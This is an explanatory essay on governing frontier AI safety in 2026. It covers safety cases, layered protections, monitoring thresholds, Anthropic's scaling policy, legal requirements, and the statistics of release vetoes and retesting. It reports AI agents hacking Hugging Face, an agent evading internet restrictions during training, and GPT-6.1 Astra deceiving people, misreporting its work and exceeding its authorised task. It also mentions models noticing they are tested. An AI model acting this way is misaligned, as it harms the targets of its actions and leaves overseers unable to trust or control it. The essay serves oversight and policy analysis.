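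On 28 September OpenAI went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be difficult, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

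OpenAI's guidelines are mostly procedural. Several senior leaders review the case, and each can veto the run, as ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should keep unalterable records of what the agents did and set thresholds that block further work if models recognise they are being tested. It also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model. Mowshowitz called them a good list to aim for, but doubted that following it all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

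It makes sense to require a standard before training as well as before release, because a model can do damage while its developers are still building it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September another agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training and queried a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours.

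By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails the others can still prevent or limit the harm. If each layer missed one dangerous action in ten and the failures were independent, only one action in 10,000 would get past all four. If every action that got past one layer also got past the rest, one in ten would. Under the 2013 post, one commenter defended layers because they needn't all fail together, while another expected a superhuman AI to find a single flaw that defeats them all. Neither could settle the question by argument, and OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its containment.

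Anthropic relies more openly on judgement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that under the policy it adopted in 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the threats, its protections and its evidence. It promises to work towards comprehensive external review of these reports. Mowshowitz thinks the policy amounts to asking for trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The company has tended to state its conclusions about risk in words rather than numbers. In a 2025 report on possible sabotage by one of its models, it rated the risk as very low but not completely negligible. Dario Amodei similarly writes, in an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that nobody can reduce the risks to "precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them "very small".

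Two people can agree that a risk is very low when one means 1% and the other means one in a million, which is a good reason to want numbers. But a number can be just as uninformative if it has no sound basis. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, studied mainly the first version of Anthropic's policy and criticised such frameworks for setting quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification. The aviation limit is useful because engineers can connect it to measured failure rates of parts, but no developer can yet connect the chance that a model would seize power to similar measurements.

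### What the law requires

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its plan for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act. The Californian law, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much they used outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire an independent auditor. The EU law requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. Neither law requires a formal proof or sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

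The United States was still debating whether to set any national requirements. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced that OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements based on a model's capabilities. Later that month, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. Such an order would in effect require independent review, but it would not specify what evidence the reviewers should accept.

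### Failed tests and passed tests

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had done badly in internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model deceived people more than its predecessor had, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

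This decision did not require a theory of superintelligence or a proof. A single genuine failure refutes the claim that a model always stays within its authorised task, but no number of passed tests can establish it, because the next situation may be different.

The same asymmetry holds when the standard is a rate. Suppose a developer may release a model only if it deceives users less than once in a thousand tasks. If testers see three deceptions in 100 tasks, they can confidently reject it, because a model that met the standard would do this badly in only about one in 6,700 tests of this size. To accept a model at 95% confidence, they need about 3,000 tasks in a row without a deception, and the result holds only for similar tasks.

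A failed test can mislead too. The scoring may be wrong, or the test may be so artificial that the failure would never occur in use. But a mistaken rejection usually costs some time and money, while a mistaken approval could cost far more. It is therefore reasonable to let a failed test block a release even when a passed one wouldn't be enough to permit it. (With proofs it is the other way round, since a failed attempt at a proof doesn't show that the system is unsafe.)

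A decision to release a model may establish little about how safely it behaves. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, and its safeguards good enough to release, but the UK AI Security Institute found that the model was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Astra's successor then failed by comparison with it. If a developer compares each model only with the previous one, its standards could slip a little with each release.

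A veto also gets weaker each time developers try again. Suppose a fault remains in every version they train, and the tests miss it one time in ten. A single version then has a 10% chance of passing, but if the developers submit ten, the chance that at least one passes is 65%, even if nobody is trying to cheat. Training a model on the tests it failed makes this worse, because the model may learn to pass them without losing the fault.

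Yudkowsky warned about this under the 2013 post. He accepted that monitors and tripwires could help, because they might reveal that an approach was unsafe while there was still time to abandon it. But he expected people to fix the visible problem instead and announce that the AI was back on track. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a new version of Astra.

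Developers can reasonably retrain a system after a failure, as engineers in every field repair what fails and test it again. But a regulator should ask to see the rejected versions as well as the approved one. If nine versions deceived their testers and the tenth did not, the nine failures are evidence about the training method that produced all ten. The regulator should also keep some tests that the developers have never seen.
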